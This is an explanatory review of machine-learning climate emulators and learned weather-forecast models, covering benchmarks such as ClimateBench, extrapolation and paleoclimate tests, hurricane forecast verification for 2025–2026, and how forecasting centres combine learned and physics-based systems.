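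A new combination, such as high carbon dioxide with very little sulfur pollution, can also make a scenario unfamiliar (Womack, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*).

### The ClimateBench test

*ClimateBench v1.0* (Watson-Parris, Rao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first standard test for scenario emulators, using simulations from the Norwegian climate model NorESM2-LM. For each year, an emulator receives two global numbers, the total carbon dioxide emitted so far and that year's methane emissions. It receives sulfur dioxide and soot emissions as maps, because the particles they produce act mostly near their sources. It returns annual maps of temperature, the difference between day and night temperatures, average rain and heavy rain.

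The 753 simulated years of training data consist of three simulations of 1850 to 2014 (with all influences, greenhouse gases only, and aerosols only) and three future scenarios up to 2100. The test is to predict SSP2-4.5 for 2080 to 2100. The designers chose this middle scenario so that emulators would interpolate.

Developers still use the test. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) applies it to monthly data, training on SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5 and testing on SSP2-4.5.

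### One coefficient for every place

Climate scientists have long had a simpler way to fill in a missing scenario, called linear pattern scaling:

$$\Delta y_i = \beta_i\, \Delta \bar{T}$$

Here $\Delta \bar{T}$ is the global mean warming, $\Delta y_i$ the change in temperature or rainfall at place $i$, and $\beta_i$ a coefficient fitted to past simulations. If a place has warmed by 1.5 K for each kelvin of global warming, the rule predicts 3 K of warming there when the world is 2 K warmer. If its rainfall has decreased by 0.1 mm a day per kelvin, the rule predicts a decrease of 0.2 mm a day.

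To start from emissions, Lütjens and colleagues added a second straight-line fit, from total carbon dioxide emissions to global warming. Leaving aside the constant that both fits include, a slope of 0.5 K per 1,000 billion tonnes would give the 2 K in the example at 4,000 billion tonnes. Because the rule uses only total carbon dioxide, it predicts the same map for any two scenarios with the same total, whatever happens to methane or aerosols. It is also known to fail in scenarios where the world overshoots a temperature and then cools.

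The 2022 comparison included pattern scaling but gave it the true global temperatures of the test scenario, while the other emulators had only emissions. Later studies therefore left pattern scaling out and named deep networks as the best performers. In a fair comparison, Lütjens and colleagues obtained the following normalised errors for the maps, where lower is better.

| Emulator | Adjustable numbers | Temperature | Day–night difference | Rain | Heavy rain |
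|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (2022) | – | 0.109 | 9.21 | 2.34 | 2.56 |
| Random forest (2022) | 47,500 | 0.108 | 9.20 | 2.52 | 2.68 |
| Neural network, CNN-LSTM (2022) | 365,000 | 0.107 | 9.92 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| ClimaX, a large pre-trained network (2023) | 108 million | 0.085 | 6.69 | 2.19 | 2.68 |
| Linear pattern scaling | 27,700 | 0.079 | 8.02 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

Pattern scaling beat every network on three of the four maps. ClimaX did better on the fourth, the difference between day and night temperatures, which depends strongly on aerosols. When the benchmark's global averages and combined scores were included, ClimaX and pattern scaling each led on six of the 12 scores.

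### Three simulations or fifty

A straight line was expected to do well on temperature, but rain responds to warming in more complicated ways. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that natural variability had distorted the ranking. ClimateBench averages three simulations of each scenario, which differ only in their starting conditions. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations averaged, so three leave 58% of the variation in a single simulation and fifty leave 14%. A flexible network can fit a wet decade in the remaining noise as if emissions had caused it, while a straight line cannot.

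NorESM2-LM had too few simulations to test this, so the team switched to MPI-ESM1.2-LR, a German model with 50 simulations per scenario. They trained pattern scaling and the CNN-LSTM network on averages of one to 50 simulations and scored both against the average of all 50. For each group size, they drew 20 random groups of simulations and trained the network 20 times on each.

For rain, pattern scaling was better than the network with three simulations, about equal with six, and worse with more. The network was better in a few draws of three simulations, so the ClimateBench result for rain could have been due to chance. For temperature, pattern scaling was better with any number of simulations.

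Splitting squared error into bias and variance explains the switch. The straight line has a bias that more data cannot remove, because the true relation is curved. The network has less bias, but its predictions vary more with the noise in its training data. This variance shrinks as the average becomes less noisy.

With all 50 simulations, the network's error on rain was 0.0748 mm a day against 0.0785 for pattern scaling, only 5% lower. On temperature, pattern scaling's error was 27% lower than the network's. The team also stopped training the network when its error on the test data stopped improving, which should have helped it. They tested only one network design, so a better one might gain more. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, likewise recommend large sets of simulations, and warn that good benchmark scores do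 not guarantee that an emulator is useful in practice.

### Holding out the coolest and warmest scenarios

ClimateBench's middle scenario doesn't test extrapolation. Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, therefore held out different data. They used ClimateSet, a similar collection covering many climate models, to train four networks to emulate each of five physics-based models: a U-Net, a ConvLSTM, ClimaX, and a version of ClimaX with its pre-trained part frozen.

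The baseline was the usual test on SSP2-4.5. In one alternative, the networks trained on 1850 to 2014 and predicted 2015 to 2023. In the others, the networks were tested on each remaining scenario in turn. The table gives the change in temperature RMSE relative to the baseline, averaged over the five climate models.

| Data held out | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX | ClimaX, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
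| 2015–2023 | −18% | −2% | −6% | −18% |
| SSP1-2.6 | +54% | −1% | +74% | +79% |
| SSP3-7.0 | −15% | 0% | +5% | −3% |
| SSP5-8.5 | +48% | 0% | +15% | +14% |

Errors changed little or fell for SSP3-7.0, which lies between two training scenarios, and rose in three of the four networks for the coolest and warmest scenarios. The results for rain were similar. Errors rose most for the coolest scenario, SSP1-2.6, although the historical data contain many cool years. Navarro and colleagues do not identify the cause. SSP1-2.6 may combine emissions in a way that the training data did not, because it cuts aerosols and methane sharply while carbon dioxide from past emissions remains in the air.

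The percentages compare errors on different data, so they mix the effect of unfamiliar conditions with the difficulty of each test. *No Epoch Like the Present* criticises such comparisons and avoids them in its own seasonal tests. The lower errors for 2015 to 2023 are weak evidence of robustness because that period directly follows the training years. Despite the ConvLSTM's steadiness, ClimaX had the lowest errors for 2015 to 2023. Navarro and colleagues leave repeated training runs to future work, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

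### Designing a scenario for training

Emulators might extrapolate better if they trained on more varied scenarios. Ai2 chose carbon dioxide levels at random in its training data so that they no longer rose in step with ocean warming. Womack and colleagues instead used a computer to search for the emissions scenarios that would be most informative for training.

They began with an arbitrary series of yearly emissions and used a simple climate model to calculate the resulting global temperature. They trained a small network on the result and tested it on a set of target scenarios. Because the program could differentiate through all of these steps, it could calculate how each year's emissions in the training series affected the test error. It then adjusted the series to reduce that error and repeated the process.

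A network trained on one scenario designed this way outperformed a network trained on six standard scenarios, even at reproducing the effects of single substances in those six. This comparison is biased towards the designed scenario, because the program had optimised it for that task. Stronger evidence came from the MIT Earth System Model, which is more complex and was not used in the search. An emulator trained on its response to the designed scenarios was more accurate than one trained on its response to the standard ones.

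The emulators predicted only global temperature or, in the MIT model, temperature by latitude, not regional rain. Still, the results suggest that climate centres could improve emulators more by running a few unusual scenarios than by running more of the usual ones.

### A benchmark that includes the real world

Better training scenarios cannot remove the errors that an emulator inherits from its physics-based model. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *ClimateBench v2.0*, and add that emulators of the kind the first benchmark tested cannot go beyond the range of climates their physics-based model simulated. The new benchmark, published in October 2026, covers projections of changes in regional temperature and rain by 2050, and is open to physics-based, learned and hybrid models.

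A model first has to pass basic physical checks, such as warming the land more than the ocean. It is then scored against observations since 2015, which developers of learned models may not use in training. One baseline is pattern scaling, with its global temperature calibrated to observations up to 2014. Its error on surface temperature after 2014 was 30% to 40% smaller than that of the median physics-based model. Several of the physics-based models warmed too fast. Pattern scaling, though simple, is therefore a demanding standard for both new and old emulators.

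The hardest tests cover unfamiliar climates. In a perfect-model test, an emulator trains only on a physics-based model's simulated past and must then predict that model's future. The benchmark supplies three physics-based models, which warm by about 2.3, 3.6 and 5.2 K when carbon dioxide doubles. An emulator that just extended the past trend might match one of them by luck, but probably not all three. However, the benchmark requires only the test on the model that warms most.

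Models also have to simulate the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, when carbon dioxide was near 190 parts per million and the world was 5 to 7 K colder. An optional test covers the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Sahara was much wetter, as pollen and old lake levels show. To pass, a model must increase summer rain over North Africa by at least 0.5 mm a day. Physics-based models have consistently underestimated this increase, so the test doesn't just reward copying them.

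### The ocean of 6,000 years ago

The mid-Holocene is useful for testing emulators because its climate differed from the pre-industrial one mainly in how sunlight was spread over the seasons and latitudes. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) used it to test an ocean emulator. They compared the emulator with a simulation by the physics-based climate model CESM2, which provided reference values at every depth.

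The emulator is a variant of Samudra, the learned ocean model in SamudrACE. It predicts temperature and salinity a month ahead from the current ocean state, the heat entering at the surface, the wind stress and the incoming sunlight. Subel and Zanna trained it on about 290 years of CESM2's pre-industrial climate. They then replaced the surface inputs with those from CESM2's mid-Holocene simulation and ran the emulator for 100 to 150 years.

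CESM2 had calculated the surface heat flow using its own ocean, so the inputs contained part of the answer. To find out how much, the researchers trained a version of the network that received the surface inputs but not the state of the ocean. They also fitted a linear rule that predicted each column of water from the inputs directly above it. The table shows how closely each model's changes between the two climates correlated with CESM2's.

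| Change between the two climates | Emulator | Network without ocean state | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal cycle of Pacific temperature, top 500 m | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Size of temperature variations, top 200 m | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Temperature pattern below the surface in strong El Niños | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Average temperature, tropical Pacific, top 1,000 m | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

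The seasonal cycle and the size of the variations are the best evidence that the emulator had learned how the ocean itself behaves, because the surface inputs alone were not enough to predict them. But the emulator's changes were too weak, and for the Pacific seasonal cycle they were about two-thirds of the right size.

The emulator also missed slow changes in the deep ocean. Between 200 and 1,000 m, its map of average temperature change had almost no correlation with CESM2's (0.01), and it did not develop the broad cooling there. Longer runs would not have helped, since its response had settled after about 75 years. When each surface input was changed separately, the sum of the emulator's responses almost exactly matched its response to changing them all together (correlation 0.99). Subel and Zanna take this as a sign that the emulator's ocean state has too little influence on how it later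 evolves.

The results also depended on how long the networks trained. Subel and Zanna saved copies of the networks during training and tested each one on the mid-Holocene. In two networks trained on the pre-industrial climate from different random starting values, the correlation for average temperature change in the Pacific stayed between 0.44 and 0.70 for about the first 50 passes through the data. It then fell to averages of 0.21 and 0.12, and skill in the Atlantic disappeared. Networks trained on the mid-Holocene and tested on the pre-industrial climate deteriorated less.

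Developers usually keep the saved copy of a model with the lowest error on held-out data from the training climate. Here that error did not reliably show which copy would respond best to new conditions. Subel and Zanna reported results from copies saved before the decline. They could identify these copies only by comparing them with CESM2's mid-Holocene simulation, and no such reference exists for the real future.

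They describe the mid-Holocene experiment as a starting point, because that climate is absent from the training data but within its range. In any ocean region, at most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene's temperatures and salinities in the top 1,000 m fell outside the pre-industrial range. In a CESM2 simulation of rising carbon dioxide, up to 0.7% did around the time the concentration had doubled. The emulator therefore had to handle new patterns but almost no new extremes, unlike the atmosphere emulators in the uniform warming tests.

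## Forecasting centres that run learned and physical models side by side

Subel and Zanna could tell which copies of their ocean emulator responded best to another climate only because they could compare them with CESM2 simulations of that climate. Weather forecasters can check their predictions against observations within days. This makes it much easier for forecasting centres to adopt learned models, and several now run them beside physics-based ones.

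### What each centre runs

ECMWF made its learned system, AIFS, operational in 2025, and *Data driven climate modelling* describes it as running alongside the centre's established tools. An ensemble version has run since July 2025.

NOAA followed in December 2025 with three systems. AIGFS makes a single learned forecast, AIGEFS makes a learned ensemble, and HGEFS pools the learned ensemble with NOAA's physics-based one. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), in early tests the learned ensemble stayed skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics-based one, and the pooled ensemble consistently beat both.

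Pooling helps when forecasts make different mistakes. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size $\sigma$, and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

When the errors of two equally accurate forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two is 13% more accurate than either forecast. At a correlation of 0.9, the gain is only 2.5%. Averaging a learned model's forecast with a physics-based one therefore improves it more than averaging it with a forecast from another learned model that tends to miss the same events.

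The Met Office, the UK's weather service, has moved more slowly. Its operational forecasts come from a physics-based model, and FastNet, the learned model it is building with the Alan Turing Institute, is still in development (Met Office). The Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* describes FastNet as an experimental system meant to work with physics-based models and expert forecasters. In *What does a “blend” of AI and physics mean for weather*, Shipway and Bain, two of the office's model development leaders, set the goal of an optimal blend of AI and physics-based modelling.

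The US National Hurricane Center has used learned models since June 2025. Its forecasters compare many models and issue an official forecast for each storm every six hours. Wallace Hogsett, then the center's science officer, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that staff verify and test each new model before forecasters rely on it. Forecasters then learn its strengths and weaknesses over many storms.

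### Two seasons of hurricane forecasts

The centre scores its own forecasts and the models' after every season. A forecast has skill if its error is smaller than that of a simple baseline, which uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the usual behaviour of past storms. The table gives average errors for the 2025 Atlantic season, converted from the figures in *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Track error is the distance in km between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, and wind error is the difference in km/h between the forecast and actual speeds of its strongest wind.

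| Forecast | Track, 1 day | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Wind, 1 day | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 | 17 | 27 | 38 |
| Google DeepMind (learned) | 49 | 123 | 321 | 17 | 27 | 41 |
| ECMWF (physics-based) | 70 | 190 | 323 | 27 | 55 | 65 |
| NOAA's GFS (physics-based) | 85 | 238 | 671 | 24 | 48 | 60 |
| HAFS (regional hurricane model) | 84 | 198 | 334 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
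| Simple baseline | 164 | 544 | 794 | 25 | 57 | 69 |

DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors up to three days ahead and was about as accurate as the official forecast on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific, its five-day track error was 22% smaller than the official forecast's, but its three-day wind error was 23% larger.

These averages come from few storms. Only 59 Atlantic forecasts reached five days, and many of them were successive forecasts of the same hurricane. Forecasters also consulted DeepMind's model while preparing the official forecast, so the two forecasts were not independent.

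Hogsett told the National Weather Service that the official forecast was more skilful and consistent than any single model. Cangialosi and colleagues find it more consistent from one forecast to the next than several leading models, but their figures show that DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones at many lead times.

The pattern continued in 2026. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the National Hurricane Center's. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled the figures. DeepMind's wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. The best wind forecasts came from HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their recent biases.

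Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle in October 2026, widened the gap between learned and physics-based forecasts. HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the center, compared the ensembles. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA put landfall too far west and at least a day late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's forecast had the landfall time right to within a few hours. The learned ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA also beat their physics-based counterparts on track. One storm proves little, but this result agrees with those for the whole season.

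Forecasters need stable forecasts as well as accurate ones. An evacuation is hard to plan if the forecast jumps every six hours, so the center changes its forecasts gradually and accepts a small loss of accuracy. Lowry notes that DeepMind's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, shifted erratically even though they had the smallest average track error.

### Why earlier learned models made storms too weak

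Learned models have only recently begun to forecast wind well. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) tested four learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet) on northern hemisphere storms from May to November 2023. Three of the four tracked storms about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model, but their wind errors grew to about 74 km/h after three days, and nearly every forecast was too weak. Even after a standard adjustment to match each storm's current strength, the learned models did worse than a simple baseline.

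DeMaria and colleagues identify two likely causes. The models trained on ERA5, which understates the strongest winds, and they trained to minimise squared or absolute error, which rewards blurring. To see how much blurring could explain, the team took an idealised storm with this wind at distance $r$ from the centre:

$$V(r) = \begin{cases} V_m\, r/r_m & r \le r_m \\ V_m\,(r_m/r)^{0.5} & r > r_m \end{cases}$$

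The storm's strongest wind $V_m$ was initially 99 km/h, at a distance $r_m$ of 40 km from its centre. The team moved the storm by 15 km, the learned models' typical growth in track error over six hours, then found the values of $V_m$ and $r_m$ that minimised the squared difference between the new storm and the displaced one. They repeated this 28 times to imitate a seven-day forecast.

The storm weakened and spread out, and by day five its ring of strongest wind was about twice as wide. It ended up about as strong as the storms in the learned models' forecasts, but those storms weakened much faster in the first day, which DeMaria and colleagues think also reflects the ERA5 training.

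The learned models still improved track forecasts when the team combined them with physics-based models. Adding all four to one of the center's usual averages of several models cut five-day track errors by 11%, an improvement that had taken the center's official forecasts more than five years to achieve. Adding them to the average for wind made the wind forecasts worse. The four models' wind forecasts also differed from one another less than half as much as those of conventional models, so their agreement would have given false confidence.

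### Learning strength from storm records

Google DeepMind's cyclone model, which its developers described in *Nature* in August 2026, was trained on different data from those earlier models. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), it learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and expert records of almost 5,000 storms. Because it trained on both, the model can learn that a storm whose centre looks weak on a 28 km grid often has much stronger winds in reality. It predicts both the global weather and the track, strength and wind structure of individual cyclones.

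The model also produces many sharp forecasts instead of one average, which avoids much of the blurring. It made 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. A smaller version with cells 111 km wide also did well, although specialists had thought that strength forecasts needed a very fine grid. Google DeepMind acknowledges that nobody fully understands why the smaller version did well.

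ECMWF reached similar accuracy differently, by leaving AIFS unchanged and training a second program to correct its storm forecasts (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*). The program combines decision trees with a small neural network. It predicts the error in AIFS's forecast from the storm's forecast track and strength and the wind, temperature and humidity around it. The team trained the program on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025.

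| Forecasts for 2025 | AIFS | AIFS with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias in strongest wind | −54 km/h | −4 km/h |
| Average error during rapid strengthening | 130 km/h | 43 km/h |

The correction cut the overall wind error to about a third of its previous size, roughly 20 km/h, which was statistically indistinguishable from the error of Google's model. The two approaches share little except training on the recorded strength of storms, so this training probably closed most of the gap. Sharper forecasts alone do not seem to be enough, because Lowry warns that the ensemble version of AIFS, which does not yet have the correction, still makes hurricanes too weak.

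Neither result shows that a learned model can forecast a storm stronger than any it has trained on. The strong storms of 2025 and 2026 had many precedents in the training records, unlike the storms in the experiment that withheld cyclones. ECMWF's correction relies partly on decision trees, which cannot extrapolate, so it may fall short for storms stronger than any in its training data. Maier-Gerber and colleagues report that every system still underestimates the peak of some storms that strengthen rapidly.

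### Errors that show within days

Doug McNeall, who leads the science of data-driven climate modelling at the Met Office, told Tandon that weather models, unlike climate projections, work on timescales where observations are plentiful and developers can check performance quickly.

A rough calculation shows how quickly forecasters could notice a cold bias. Suppose a model's five-day temperature forecasts have a bias of −0.35 K, and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 2 K. The average error over $n$ independent forecasts is uncertain by $2/\sqrt{n}$ K. The bias is twice that uncertainty after about 130 forecasts:

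$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 2}{0.35}\right)^2 \approx 131$$

At one place, this would take four months of daily forecasts, or longer because errors on successive days are related. Forecasters who pooled 20 distant regions would need about a week. A projection for 2060 can't be checked until 2060, and then against only one outcome.

Each new forecast starts from the observed atmosphere, so errors from the previous week do not carry over as they would in a long climate simulation.

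Some failures are immediately obvious. In three of the more than 1,200 forecasts that DeMaria and colleagues examined, the first version of FourCastNet produced winds above 900 km/h. The team discarded these forecasts because any forecaster would have done the same. The 1.6 K jump in Ai2's 1,000-year simulation would be much harder to recognise as an error in a projection, where users expect warming.

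Frequent checking protects forecasters much less against rare events. One version of FourCastNet was trained without strong hurricanes, and routine verification would have revealed its weakness only when a strong hurricane arrived. The Atlantic had 23 episodes of rapid strengthening in 2025, enough for the center to compare models every year, but a heatwave far beyond any precedent may occur only once in a model's working life.

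### Retraining on recent years

If verification reveals a cold bias, developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on recent weather. ECMWF already does this with AIFS, and NOAA made AIGFS by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*.

Land has warmed by about 0.28 K per decade in ERA5. AIFS's main training period, 1979 to 2022, is centred about 25 years before 2026, so land is now roughly 0.7 K warmer than it was then. Its fine-tuning period, 2016 to 2022, is centred only seven years back, when land was about 0.2 K cooler than it is now. If the cold bias grows in proportion to the warming since training, fine-tuning could remove up to about 70% of it. The real effect is probably smaller, because the fine-tuning is short compared with the main training.

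There is little direct evidence for this. The 2023 forecasts by Rackow and colleagues are inconclusive because Pangu-Weather, the only one of their models without fine-tuning on ECMWF data, drifted cold even when started from 1955. The Aurora experiment by Xiong and colleagues gives better evidence that updating helps. By 2022, the version that kept adjusting to its latest errors had an RMSE about 18% lower than the version frozen in 1968. However, that figure measures total error and does not isolate the cold bias.

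A cleaner test would fine-tune copies of one model on different recent periods, start their forecasts from the same weather conditions and compare their average errors, especially on the hottest days. Those days matter most because fine-tuning adds few of them to the training data. Seven summers at any one place may not include a day so hot that it is expected only once in ten summers.

### Where a forecast starts

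Retraining does not make a learned model independent of physics. Nearly all of them start from an analysis, which a forecasting centre makes by correcting a short physics-based forecast with new observations. For a single temperature, the calculation is

$$x_a = x_f + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_o^2}\,(y - x_f)$$

Here $x_f$ is the short forecast, $y$ is the observation, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$ are their typical errors. If the forecast is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 K, and a thermometer shows 12 °C with a typical error of 0.5 K, the analysis is 11.6 °C. Where there is no observation nearby, the analysis stays at 10 °C. Real systems solve this for the whole atmosphere at once and use each observation to correct surrounding areas too.

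This dependence also delays learned forecasts, because even a fast model cannot start until the analysis is ready. DeMaria and colleagues therefore class learned models as "late", like physics-based ones. Hurricane forecasters usually have only the previous run, which they adjust to match the storm's current position and strength.

Some developers are trying to train models more directly on observations. DeepMind's use of storm records and NeuralGCM's use of satellite rainfall in training are partial steps. Maier-Gerber and colleagues suggest adding satellite images, satellite wind measurements and ocean heat to their storm correction. Aardvark Weather, which Anna Allen, Richard Turner and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published in 2025, goes further by making forecasts from satellite, station, ship and balloon observations without a physics-based analysis. It beat NOAA's GFS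 on many scores on a coarse grid, but its developers used ERA5 in training. ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP learns only from observations.

If such models become as accurate as the best current systems, forecasting centres could work without physics-based analyses. Warming would still be a problem, because past observations, like reanalyses, come from a cooler climate.

### Replace, blend or run both

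The argument for replacing physics-based forecasts rests mostly on forecast scores, though learned models are also far cheaper to run. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who has advised the center, told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that DeepMind's model was the best-performing computer model forecasters had ever seen. WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Florida, had already reported that the DeepMind model's results suggested AI might soon overtake physics-based models. William Collins was more measured, telling Tandon that AI systems were competitive with the world's leading physics-based ones.

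Sebastian Engelke and Zhongwei Zhang, who worked together on the benchmark of broken records, want forecasters to keep running both learned and physics-based models. Zhang advises in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) that "for high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI". Engelke argues that physical laws still hold when the atmosphere enters a state that nobody has observed, while neural networks struggle to extrapolate. Later results on learned ensembles weaken this argument for record heat, but it is stronger for wind. A second model with different errors is also useful even if it is somewhat less accurate, as NOAA's pooled ensemble shows.

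McNeall favours combining learned and physical models more closely for climate work. He told Tandon that AI could emulate or speed up physics-based models, which would make information about climate risk cheaper while keeping the physical understanding behind it. His Met Office colleagues Shipway, Bain et al. (2026) argue that using both approaches side by side could bring new science into forecasts in a trusted and practical way, and classify the many ways of blending them. Schmidt adds that physics-based models allow scientists to check an emulator and decide how far to trust it.

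Hogsett's answer to whether AI would replace human forecasters was a "resounding 'no'". He told the National Weather Service that experts have to evaluate the growing number of models and turn their output into a clear message about risk.

Running both kinds of model raises the question of who should pay. An agency that stopped making long physics-based forecasts would save a lot of computing. Each run of ECMWF's ensemble simulates 750 days, from 50 forecasts of 15 days each, while an analysis covers twelve hours, which the computer goes over several times. The agency would still need the analysis and the observations behind it. Eos' *The AI Revolution in Weather Forecasting Is Here* describes the satellites and radar networks as expensive and requiring specialised expertise.

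Governments pay for most of this, while companies can train on public reanalyses and start their forecasts from public analyses. There is a reasonable case for asking those companies to contribute. There is also a case for continued public funding, because analyses and warnings benefit everyone and Google DeepMind has released its hurricane models for others to use.

The choice also affects countries that cannot afford either kind of system. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and Teckentrup, 2026) connects the spread of these tools to global inequality. A small version of DeepMind's model runs in a free online notebook, so a weather service without a supercomputer can now make its own global forecasts. The service still has to get its starting analysis from one of the few centres that run a global physics-based model.
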